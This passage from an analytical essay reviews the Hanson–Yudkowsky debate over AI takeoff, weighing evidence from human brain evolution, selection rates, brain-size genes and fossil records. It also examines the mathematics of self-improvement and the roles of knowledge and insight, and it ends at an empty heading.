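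In his 2008 dialogue, Yudkowsky used the character of the Skeptic to mock reasoning from the percentage of DNA that humans and chimpanzees share. But inferring from 95 per cent shared DNA that the brain is nearly unchanged is no safer. In 2011 Yudkowsky added that the figure might mislead, since the remaining differences were probably concentrated in the brain. This looks wrong, at least for proteins. The proteins that have changed fastest between the two species mostly serve immunity and reproduction, and those at work in the brain have changed slowly.

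### How much selection could have done

At Jane Street Yudkowsky also argued from the rate of natural selection, without counting DNA letters. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays the same size, on average fourteen of the sixteen must die or fail to reproduce. Choosing two out of sixteen means choosing one in eight, which takes three yes-or-no decisions, or three bits. Mammals usually have fewer children, and many die for reasons unrelated to their genes, so he estimated a rate of about one bit per generation for a whole species.

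Five million years is 250,000 generations of twenty years. At one bit per generation, that makes 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, roughly the length of a 5,000-word article in plain text. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, 24,000 times as much. Yoo and colleagues put the human-chimpanzee split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million. With these dates and generations of twenty to thirty years, the total is between 23 and 44 kilobytes.

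Whether 31 kilobytes is small depends on what selection does with it. It is enough to specify 125,000 DNA letters, less than one per cent of the substitutions in the human lineage. It is also ten bits for each of some 25,000 genes, enough to set every gene's activity to one of a thousand levels. A programmer can write a working neural network, including its learning rule, in less than 31 kilobytes. A new learning method would easily fit, so we can't tell from the total whether human ancestors acquired one.

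In 2007 Yudkowsky used the one-bit figure in a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, to argue that mammals could not keep more than 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA intact against copying errors. He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. He added a notice to the post asking readers not to cite the calculation.

In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky later explained that he had wrongly assumed each death removes only one harmful mutation. Sex distributes mutations unevenly, and the children who carry the most are the likeliest to die, so one death can remove many mutations. If the worse half of every generation fails to breed, selection can maintain an amount of DNA that grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At the mammalian rate of about one error per hundred million letters,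 the entire genome could be meaningful.

Yudkowsky kept the speed limit of roughly one bit per generation because species didn't seem to gain thousands. The limit is therefore a rule of thumb based on observation rather than a theorem, and in 2011 he told the audience that there was another argument for a faster rate.

Some published limits are lower than Yudkowsky's and others are higher. R. P. Worden, whose 1995 paper supplied the reasoning about sixteen children, calculated that one part of an organism could typically gain only a small fraction of a bit per generation. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain would have gained about three kilobytes since the split. David MacKay concluded in 1999 that an asexual population could gain up to about one bit per generation, but a sexual one could gain something like the square root of its genome size, which for humans means tens of thousands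 of bits. His model assumes that each variant adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes, which is rarely true of real bodies.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measured how far selection moves the likely outcomes of evolution away from those that mutation and chance alone would produce. They proved that the gain per generation can't exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much individuals vary in fitness, and that sexual reproduction doubles this limit.

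Their work also explains why Worden, and the geneticist Motoo Kimura before him, arrived at much stricter limits. A useful variant that first appears in one member of a population of a hundred would take over by luck alone about one time in a hundred. If only its carriers bred, its success would be certain at once, and selection would gain one bit for each bit it used. Weak selection only improves the variant's odds, but it can gain up to a hundred bits for each bit used. Kimura and Worden left luck out of their models, so they considered only the first, less efficient case. Thousands of variants with tiny effects influence a trait like brain size, and selection on each of them is weak.

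The new ceiling is about 1,400 bits per generation, or 45 megabytes since the split, assuming a variance of 0.1 in relative fitness and 10,000 breeding adults, a round number that geneticists often use for human ancestors. With the 198,000 that Yoo and colleagues estimate for the common ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, the ceiling would exceed the capacity of the genome. Actual gains must have been far lower, because much selection only preserves what is already there and because variants at different places in the genome interfere with each other. Even so, 31 kilobytes is a guess and not a maximum, so it can't support Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that there had been no time for major changes to the architecture of the brain.

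One bit of selection can also change much more than one bit of DNA. In the comments on the 2007 post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a genome can copy and rearrange large blocks of itself, so many letters can become useful after few acts of selection. Yudkowsky agreed that his speed limit did not apply to the number of letters altered. He wrote that when a gene is accidentally copied and the copy then mutates, the species can end up with two complicated proteins much sooner than a letter-by-letter count would suggest.

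### Genes that only humans have

Accidental copying of this kind produced the best-known human genes for brain growth. Yoo and colleagues list ARHGAP11, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C among the human-specific genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

The human-specific gene ARHGAP11B shows how little DNA such a change can require. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Later, one letter in the copy changed from C to G. This altered how cells edit the gene's RNA, removing 55 letters and giving the protein a new ending. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that mouse embryos with the human gene made more basal progenitors, the dividing cells that supply many of the neurons in a large cortex. The normally smooth mouse cortex also began to fold in some of these embryos. When the researchers later tested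 a version of the gene without the single-letter change, it did not increase the number of basal progenitors.

Mice are distant relatives of humans, so other experiments used primates. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B into marmosets, small monkeys with almost smooth brains, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. Another group tested the gene in organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding it to chimpanzee organoids increased the number of basal progenitors, and blocking its action in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level.

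NOTCH2NL is also an incomplete copy of an older gene. Chimpanzees and gorillas have broken versions of it, and a repair in the human line seems to have made it work three or four million years ago. Two teams reported in 2018 that it keeps progenitor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Human organoids without it matured sooner and stayed smaller. People missing the stretch of chromosome 1 containing these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, although other genes there may contribute.

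SRGAP2C affects the connections between neurons, called synapses, rather than the number of neurons. It makes synapses mature more slowly and lets more of them form. In mice with the human gene, neurons in the cortex received more input from other parts of the cortex, and the mice got better at a task that required telling textures apart.

In 2025 Debra Silver's group at Duke University reported on HARE5, a control sequence of the kind King and Wilson had in mind, which raises the activity of a gene involved in brain growth. Mice with the human version grew a larger cortex with more neurons. In tests on human and chimpanzee cells, the group traced the human version's stronger effect to just four DNA letters.

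These experiments are good evidence that tiny changes in DNA can enlarge a cortex, but weaker evidence about intelligence. An organoid can't solve problems, and a slightly bigger cortex doesn't give a mouse human-like intelligence. Researchers also picked these genes because only humans have them, and few people have looked as hard for chimpanzee genes that changed the chimpanzee brain.

The experiments also do not point to a single decisive gene. The copying events happened millions of years apart, the earliest long before brains began to grow much. Hominins three million years ago still had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If ARHGAP11B was already working by then, it was not enough by itself to produce a much larger brain.

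### Bigger or rewired

Yudkowsky's figures for the brain varied, partly because he changed the comparison. In "Hard Takeoff" he wrote that humans have a brain three times as large as that of "a standard primate our size", and a prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning, six times as large. Later in the post he said that human cranial volume was about four times a chimpanzee's and that hominin brains had grown fivefold in five million years. In his technical report for the e-book he used the sixfold figure for the prefrontal cortex again, but as a comparison with chimpanzees.

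| Human compared with | Measure | Debate figure | Approximate measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical primate of the same body size | Brain volume | 3 times | 3 times |
| Chimpanzee | Brain volume | 4 times | 3.5 times (1,350 against 390 cubic centimetres) |
| Earliest hominins | Brain volume | 5 times | Under 4 times |
| Chimpanzee | Neurons in the cortex | None given | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Chimpanzee | Prefrontal grey matter | 6 times | 4 times |
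| Chimpanzee | White matter beneath the prefrontal cortex | None given | 6 times |

The neuron counts come from neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's method of dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex. A later count in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex found 3.7 billion, or about 7.4 billion for both halves. Humans therefore have a little over twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, in a brain three and a half times the size. One extra round of doubling among the progenitor cells that produce cortical neurons would create about that difference in neurons, which makes it easier to see how a few genes acting on those cells could matter so much.

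Herculano-Houzel called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". It weighs about as much as expected for a primate brain with 86 billion neurons, whereas a rodent brain with that many would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primates pack neurons densely, and human ancestors had this advantage long before they split from chimpanzees.

Researchers have disagreed most about the prefrontal cortex, because a disproportionate increase there would suggest more than simple enlargement. Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They counted as prefrontal everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Chad Donahue and colleagues objected in 2018 that this boundary misses a good deal of prefrontal cortex, especially in humans.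 Using brain scans and boundaries based on the tissue's structure and function, they found that the region's share of the cortex was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaque monkeys, but only 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. Its share of the white matter underneath, which carries connections, was 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

These results conflict less than they seem. Gabi's group counted neurons, while Donahue's measured volume, and a region can grow in volume without gaining neurons in proportion. In the comparison with chimpanzees, the dispute is over a difference of about 20 per cent in grey matter. Multiplying the general enlargement of the brain by these shares makes human prefrontal grey matter about four times the chimpanzee's and the white matter beneath it about six times. Yudkowsky's sixfold figure is therefore too high for the grey matter but about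 right for the white matter.

Further evidence for rewiring comes from the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking frontal and temporal regions that humans use for language. James Rilling and colleagues found in 2008 that it reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. In a 2023 comparison of one region of the temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey, nearly the same types of cell appeared in all of them, but a few hundred genes, many of them active at synapses, had a pattern of activity seen only in humans.

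*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a reply to Yudkowsky's remarks at Jane Street, argues that matching brain areas can be wired differently inside. Damage to one small region can destroy the ability to recognise a glove while leaving sight intact, which suggests specialised circuits that a list of areas would not reveal. The essay also criticises Yudkowsky for inferring that the brain must contain a thousand deep insights. But the transcript it relies on is faulty at that point, and in the e-book he says nobody can claim the brain probably contains that many. The wiring objection still applies to his argument from similar brain areas.

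Both readings remain possible, but there is more evidence for enlargement than for rewiring. Researchers have found human-specific wiring, including some that probably matters for language, but no major new area or new overall layout. Some of the rewiring may also follow from growth, since a larger brain can't keep the same proportion of its neurons connected to each other without its wiring taking up a larger share of its volume. This evidence fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that improvements in the brain's "software" almost certainly mattered far more than its size, and that brains had grown larger because better software made extra volume worth having. Anatomists can't rule this out, because a better way of learning might leave few traces in the size and layout of a brain. Unlike the growth, though, the improved software hasn't been measured and is still a conjecture.

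## What brain growth says about returns to intelligence

Yudkowsky also answered a common objection to self-improving AI by pointing to the few million years evolution took to get from an ape's brain to a human one. The objection is that intelligence may have sharply diminishing returns. Each improvement to a mind may be much harder to find than the last, so an AI working on itself would soon spend enormous effort on tiny gains.

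Yudkowsky replied in June 2008 that natural selection had acted on the human line with roughly constant force, and that equal gains in intelligence had apparently not taken exponentially longer each time. If each gain had required ten times the effort of the one before, it would have taken ten times as long, and evolution would have produced a fairly clever animal early on and then almost stopped. In December he added that a human brain doesn't need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, or a thousand times as many genes, although people can build toys a thousand times as good as chimpanzees can. He concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns up to the human level, and that returns had probably risen a little.

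This argument doesn't depend on a threshold separating apes from humans, but it does require that brains improved at a steady or rising pace and that the effort behind the improvement stayed the same.

### Fossil brains and their dates

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the technical report included in the debate e-book, Yudkowsky put 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an upright hominin with an ape-sized brain, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Brain volume was roughly 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, 900 in *Homo erectus* and 1,350 in modern humans, so each step added about the same amount. At constant effort, a second step twice as hard as the first would have taken 6.4 million years, and one ten times as hard would have taken 32 million, but it took 1.8 million. Yudkowsky's first interval is probably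 too long, since the oldest known *Australopithecus* fossils date from about 4.2 million years ago, but a corrected interval of about 2.3 million years is still longer than the second.

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that named species are arbitrary markers and that other fossils would give other ratios. He answered that throat shapes, tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes all seemed to him to follow a straight or slightly steepening trend. In 2008 he had written that he knew of no "speed bumps" on the way.

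Brain growth seems to have paused at least once. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, drew on fourteen earlier studies and grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years. Brain volume changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stayed level until 0.7 million, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. In round figures, it rose from 450 to 900 cubic centimetres in the first phase of growth, which took half a million years, and from 900 to 1,350 in the second, which took 0.7 million. The second phase was somewhat slower in absolute terms and much slower in percentage terms, since volume rose by only half instead of doubling. Still, nothing here resembles a tenfold increase in difficulty. The 800,000 years without growth also don't look like the effect of steadily increasing difficulty, since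 growth resumed afterwards.

Other researchers have found that hominin brain growth accelerated. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, covered about seven million years, allowed for body size, and separated changes within each hominin species from differences between species. They found that growth happened mainly within species and was faster in the more recent ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports that hominin brain growth, relative to what is normal for primates, sped up over time.

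Drawing a single line through all the skulls can mislead because it ignores the separation between species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* traces this habit to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who argued in 1950 that only one hominin species could exist at a time. Several often lived side by side, so an upward trend could partly reflect large-brained species replacing small-brained ones. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* attributes 64 or 88 per cent of the increase to growth within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. The fossils fit a straight line, a gentle acceleration or a pair of bursts, and they all but exclude the steep slowdown that Yudkowsky was arguing against.

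### Bigger brains and better brains

The argument is about how hard it is to improve a mind, and brain volume is only a proxy for that. Yudkowsky attributed most of the human advantage to better algorithms. He reasoned that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would have taken much less time. If he was right, the fossil record shows the growth in brain size, which was easy for evolution, but not the improvement in algorithms.

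Yudkowsky tried to connect better algorithms and brain growth with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little to its owner, or if extra neurons added little to thinking, evolution would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. He inferred that better algorithms had made additional neurons more valuable, and that neither extra neurons nor extra thinking had run into sharply diminishing returns.

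The inference shows the direction of the effect but, as Yudkowsky admitted, very little about its size. It also depends on the assumption that the brain became more efficient. Food could have become easier to get instead. Hominins who ate meat and cooked their food had more energy to spare, which might have let them support a larger brain of the same design. Or larger brains could have become more useful, because a better learner gains more when there are more skills to learn from others. In both cases brains would grow without any better algorithm, and the growth would show nothing about how hard better algorithms are to find.

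Evidence from recent evolution points the other way, if anything. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and many people have unusually large heads even though their mothers survived childbirth. Yudkowsky concluded from this that there was no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. In a note he added that the returns on thinking, or on extra neurons, might have levelled off significantly compared with earlier periods. This concession is important because a critic of his argument would expect returns to fall off at about the human level.

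He pointed out, however, that ability could keep rising even if the number of children levelled off. John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his standard example of extreme intelligence, had one child. Von Neumann's brain also wasn't visibly much larger than average. Among living people, brain volume correlates at about 0.3 with measured intelligence, which leaves roughly nine-tenths of the variation to other causes. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average and are not superintelligent. Within the human range, then, greater size alone brings only modest gains.

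### Was selection constant?

To infer from steady brain growth that improvements did not get harder to find, we must also assume that selection for intelligence stayed equally strong. If selection had become ten times stronger as improvements became ten times harder to find, the fossils would look the same.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that selection on brains might have intensified in the last few million years, through mate choice or because survival had come to depend more on brains. In 2013 he wrote that competition between scorpions may depend on armour, while competition between hominins depended increasingly on wits, and he considered the possibility that selection for intelligence had risen a thousandfold since *Homo erectus*. Püschel told Big Think that the results of the 2024 study suggested "different intensities and durations of selective pressures" within the various hominin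 lineages and cast doubt on a single, uniform cause. On this evidence, the premise of constant selection is probably false as stated.

Yudkowsky argued that his conclusion still holds because of how mutations spread. A new mutation that raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which would take 768 generations, or nearly 20,000 years. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, only about one such mutation in 1,700 would succeed, and it would take almost two million years. If improvements to the brain had come to offer so small an advantage, brain evolution would have nearly stopped, however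 many rivals were competing on intelligence.

The arithmetic puts a lower limit on how many extra children a mutation brings, but doesn't directly measure how much the mutation improves thinking. The two need not be proportional. Yudkowsky gave the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everybody wants the cleverest available mate and a slight edge in wit brings a disproportionate reproductive advantage. Accumulated skills could have a similar effect if a slightly better learner can acquire a whole set of skills that a slightly worse one can't. The formula also describes single new mutations, whereas the thousands of variants behind a trait like brain size can all become a little more or less common together without any of them spreading through the whole population.

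Yudkowsky also argued that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, the leading species would have slowed down and those behind it, for which improvements were still easy, would have caught up. No species would be far ahead of all the others, as with poison, which many species have evolved. Chimpanzees should then have had time to develop at least a protolanguage, words without grammar, while hominins were developing syntax, which is harder. This assumes that chimpanzees were under similar pressure to develop language, but an ape that does well in a forest without speech may not be. Hominins also had close competitors for most of their history, including Neanderthals, who have since died out.

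Yudkowsky's best defence is that extra selection can't speed up every kind of change. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, B can't spread widely until A is common, and mutation C may depend on both. Evolution can work on many separate improvements at once, but a long chain of dependent ones takes many generations even under strong selection. Yudkowsky used this to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains after so much selection. It also limits how far stronger selection could have made up for rising difficulty, at least where the improvements depended on one another.

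By 2013 Yudkowsky had in effect given up the claim that returns to intelligence were rising. If selection on intelligence grew stronger over time, linear returns would be enough to explain brains that grew at an accelerating rate. He still thought that only a "baroque" reading of the evidence could produce diminishing returns. That seems right if "diminishing" means a collapse, but a moderate decline in returns, offset by a moderate increase in selection, would fit the evidence without a baroque reading.

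### Past the human level

Hanson wrote in "What Core Argument?", on 10 December 2008, that Yudkowsky had "some story" about chimpanzee and human brain sizes that was supposed to show that designing minds doesn't get harder. Hanson said he had "yet to comprehend this argument". Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was claiming only that diminishing returns hadn't set in by the human level, not that they never would. He expected them not to set in for some time after it, partly because he saw nothing special about that level and partly because human thinking has many visible flaws.

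Hanson did not see why flaws in human thinking should imply that returns to intelligence don't diminish. Yudkowsky replied that one could go beyond humans simply by correcting the flaws. He said scientists spend most of their mental effort on red herrings, clinging to silly ideas and going to the bathroom, and guessed that removing this waste would speed up the thinking behind key insights at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

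Hanson's objection is correct but incomplete. Flaws in human minds show that better minds are possible, but returns to intelligence depend on how hard those minds are to find. A slowdown exactly at the human level would be an odd coincidence if engineers started without human examples, but they can study human minds and learn from human writing, which provide examples only up to about that level.

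In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the related worry that humans had made a one-time gain. Perhaps humans outdid chimpanzees mostly because there are more of them and they can share what they know. A species that goes from passing on none of its knowledge to passing on 1 per cent might multiply its achievements enormously, while going from 1 per cent to 99 might add much less. In that case, an AI that shared knowledge perfectly would gain little over humanity. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only just over such a threshold, and that he was very sceptical that all the big thresholds lay in the past when people still can't extend their brains onto new hardware or rewrite them. He conceded that one-time gains were hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

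He also tried to apply the evolutionary evidence to engineering. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first part and under two million over the second. The order of difficulty could differ for engineers, but in his view nothing suggests that it does. He allowed one exception, which is that engineers might match *Homo erectus* at most tasks with a machine that worked quite differently, as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. This exception seems large, because an AI that learns language and science from human writing does not pass through anything resembling *Homo erectus*.

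### When improvement feeds on itself

Better brains did not make natural selection any better at improving brains. An AI that redesigns itself would be different, because its improvements could help it make further ones. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner of a $100 bond paying 10 per cent spends the interest every year, the total return is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. This growth is linear, *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total return, *t* is time in years and *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on the amount already accumulated. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *y* is now the total invested and *m* the interest rate, and its solution for an initial $1 is the exponential *y* = e^(*mt*). Over thirty years, the $100 bond earns $300 if the owner spends the interest and about $1,645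 if the owner reinvests it each year.

Yudkowsky argued that constant selection had produced brains that improved at a linear or mildly accelerating rate. Those brains then stayed much the same while producing knowledge that grew exponentially or a little faster. In a self-improving AI, the knowledge would also improve the brain that produced it. He doubted that anyone could solve equations that describe a real AI, but he thought it was clear that such a loop should either die out or explode. He called the narrow gap between the two, where growth stays steady and moderate, the soft-takeoff keyhole.

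Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement loops that die out. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code makes it faster once, perhaps by half, but repeating the process brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program by Doug Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, used these to make a few more improvements, and then stopped making progress. There was no comparable example of a loop that exploded.

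The keyhole is narrow if each improvement leads on average to a fixed number *k* of further ones, as with neutrons in a reactor. At a *k* of 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all and then the process stops, while at 1.1 it grows without limit. If returns diminish gradually instead, so that the rate of improvement rises with some power of ability between zero and one, growth neither stops nor explodes. With a square root, for example, a mind four times as able improves only twice as fast, and ability that starts at 1 reaches 36 after ten units of time and 2,601 after a hundred. The soft-takeoff region is therefore quite wide in this family of equations. Takeoff could still be fast, because a unit of time could be an hour or a year.

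Hanson made a similar complaint, writing that the mathematics can suggest growth to infinity if one picks two things that speed each other up and leaves out everything else. He argued that a real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than all the "muting effects" working against it.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes this objection more seriously than the posts of 2008 did. Yudkowsky lists cases with conflicting patterns: chess programs need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in rating, while evolution needed no exponential increase in time to produce humans. He concludes that no single law of growth covers them all, and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve. He then describes three possible outcomes for an AI that reinvests its gains. The process fizzles if *k* is below 1, resembles the present world economy if *k* is slightly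 above 1, and explodes if *k* is far above 1.

In the report, the speed of growth depends on delay as well as on *k*. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Building a chip factory or waiting for a laboratory result would delay an AI in the same way, whereas rewriting its own software might not. Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer improvements that bring quick returns. That is reasonable, but the AI may run out of them.

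### Four chimpanzees and one human

Hanson's comparison with the economy assumes that adding AIs would be somewhat like adding workers. Yudkowsky thought this missed the most important point. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, he wrote in "Hard Takeoff", but four chimps do not equal one human, and sixty squirrels do not equal one chimp. If many small brains did as well as one large one, evolution could have given humans four chimpanzee-sized brains instead. The neurons in one brain exchange information constantly and in great detail, while separate brains have to compress their thoughts into words or gestures. One scientist who has read every paper in a field can notice connections that a thousand scientists might miss if each had read only some of the papers.

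Yudkowsky expected that, for the same number of neurons or processors, running more minds would bring the smallest gains, bigger or faster minds would bring larger ones, and better-designed minds the largest. In computing, one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. He criticized Hanson's model of the future, in which computers run ever more copies of human-like minds, for leaving out everything except quantity. Hanson replied to a draft of Yudkowsky's report that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean thinking it negligible, and that models usually have to leave out important things.

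Comparing four chimpanzees with one human only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. He said himself that algorithms are one reason the chimpanzees fall short, so the comparison can't show the effect of brain size alone. The human has also learned from thousands of other people.

As evidence about groups of people, Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, even though Yudkowsky estimated that the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov. The team still played far better than its best members could have individually, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's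 online discussions during the match, and he added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

Science was a larger test of diminishing returns. The number of researchers and papers has grown exponentially, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. This looks like the steep decline in returns that he denied for evolution. He blamed the way people work together, including bureaucracy, slow training and limited room for new leaders, and thought that one AI spread over more hardware would avoid most of these problems. In a note, he mentioned that later science may instead be harder than earlier science. If so, a larger mind would meet the same difficulty, which would not show up in the growth of hominin brains because hominins were not doing physics while their brains grew.

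## Hanson's reply that culture and knowledge made the difference

Hanson's best-known answer to the chimpanzee argument is that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, and that this took no great improvement in the design of the brain. He gave this answer mainly in 2011. In June 2008, Yudkowsky was the one crediting human achievements to skills that people hand on through language and writing. Hanson took him to mean that culture, writing and science caused the three great jumps in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry). He disputed the explanations for farming and industry, and wrote that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. That November he wrote that protohumans had "stumbled on key brain innovations", which sounds much like Yudkowsky's view. In 2008 Hanson argued more generally that a mind's power comes mostly from what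 it knows, and his later explanation of human success grew out of that.

### What Lenat learned from EURISKO

Both men admired EURISKO, Doug Lenat's program that improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that lets a mind skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and Hanson defended that conclusion in "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December 2008. Lenat thought programs learn slowly because they know so little, much as a reader who knows nothing about a subject gets little from an article on it. He believed people would have to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself.

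Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had written in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI, and that researchers could get only so far by fiddling with "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation). Hanson agreed that Cyc had faults and held only a small fraction of common sense. But if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, anyone building a serious AI should want to import Cyc's knowledge. And if researchers overrated architecture, a takeoff driven by architecture became less plausible.

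Lenat's theory also contains a feedback loop, since the more a system knows, the faster it learns. It too predicts an acceleration, but one that favours whoever already holds the most knowledge, usually a large community. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that Cyc was supposed to take off once it knew enough and "totally didn't". Hanson answered that it apparently didn't know enough yet, and a few days later he allowed that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong form. This defence is weak, because a theory is hard to refute if any failure can be blamed on too few facts. Yudkowsky treated Cyc's long failure as mild evidence against the theory, which seems about right.

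Yudkowsky also denied that Cyc held any knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms, but "Paris" would become one meaningless label linked to others. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action, and that scrambling every word a person hears or speaks would destroy that person's ability to converse too. This is partly right, although the person could still cook dinner and find the way home. Hanson also rejected the comparison with chimpanzees, since computers already did many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He wrote that "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best ability for AI researchers to pursue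 early on.

Five days later, in "Shared AI Wins", Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way, because both need a great deal of good content as well as good structure. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said it does, but that its genes also predispose it to look for certain patterns, and that adults direct its attention and tell it a lot of things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI learning in much the same way, but with fewer expectations built in at the start. Hanson still thought the AI's builders would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

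Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an AI to learn from what humans already knew. They disagreed about how hard that would be and how much a better learner could gain from material available to everyone.

### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up" (7 December), Hanson estimated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would increase that power only about a millionfold, so a local takeoff would need many more insights or much bigger ones.

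Whether a million is too little depends on how much the AI has to improve. Hanson estimated more than twenty orders of magnitude, while Yudkowsky estimated two to six before the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson rounded his figure to sixty doublings, but twenty orders of magnitude is about 66, since each factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Growth required | Insights needed if each doubles power | Insights needed if each multiplies power by ten |
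|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude (Yudkowsky's low figure) | 7 | 2 |
| 6 orders of magnitude (Yudkowsky's high figure) | 20 | 6 |
| 20 orders of magnitude (Hanson) | 67 | 20 |

Hanson thought twenty insights would fall hopelessly short, but they would be just enough to reach the top of Yudkowsky's range. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the size of the task. A project needs far more growth to outproduce the whole world than to invent a decisive technology first.

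The calculation also treats each insight as a single multiplication, so it undervalues insights that speed up all later improvement. If a system's power doubles every year, it grows a millionfold in twenty years. If an insight makes it double every six months instead, it grows a trillionfold in the same time. Hanson believed that human origins involved a change of this kind. He wrote in 2011 that whatever appeared first in humans raised the growth rate of the population they could support, without immediately letting them support a larger one.

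Hanson expected few insights because, in his years in AI research, he had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" in systems that had too little content. He thought university researchers had little incentive to supply the content because small additions to a large project are hard to publish. In another exchange he remarked that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions. The chimpanzee comparison bears mostly on whether they exist.

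In "Two Visions of Heritage", on 9 December, Hanson applied the same idea to all of history. He saw what people inherit from the past as mostly a slow accumulation of content in cells, minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industry. People rely on the newer layers where they can, because those grow faster. He took Yudkowsky to expect an AI that would reinvent everything from its architecture and raw data and have little use for the rest of this inheritance. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he wrote that a small group of teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, would be enough for a well-designed mind. He expected the AI to use the human inheritance but to need much less of it than people do.

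### New York and the desert

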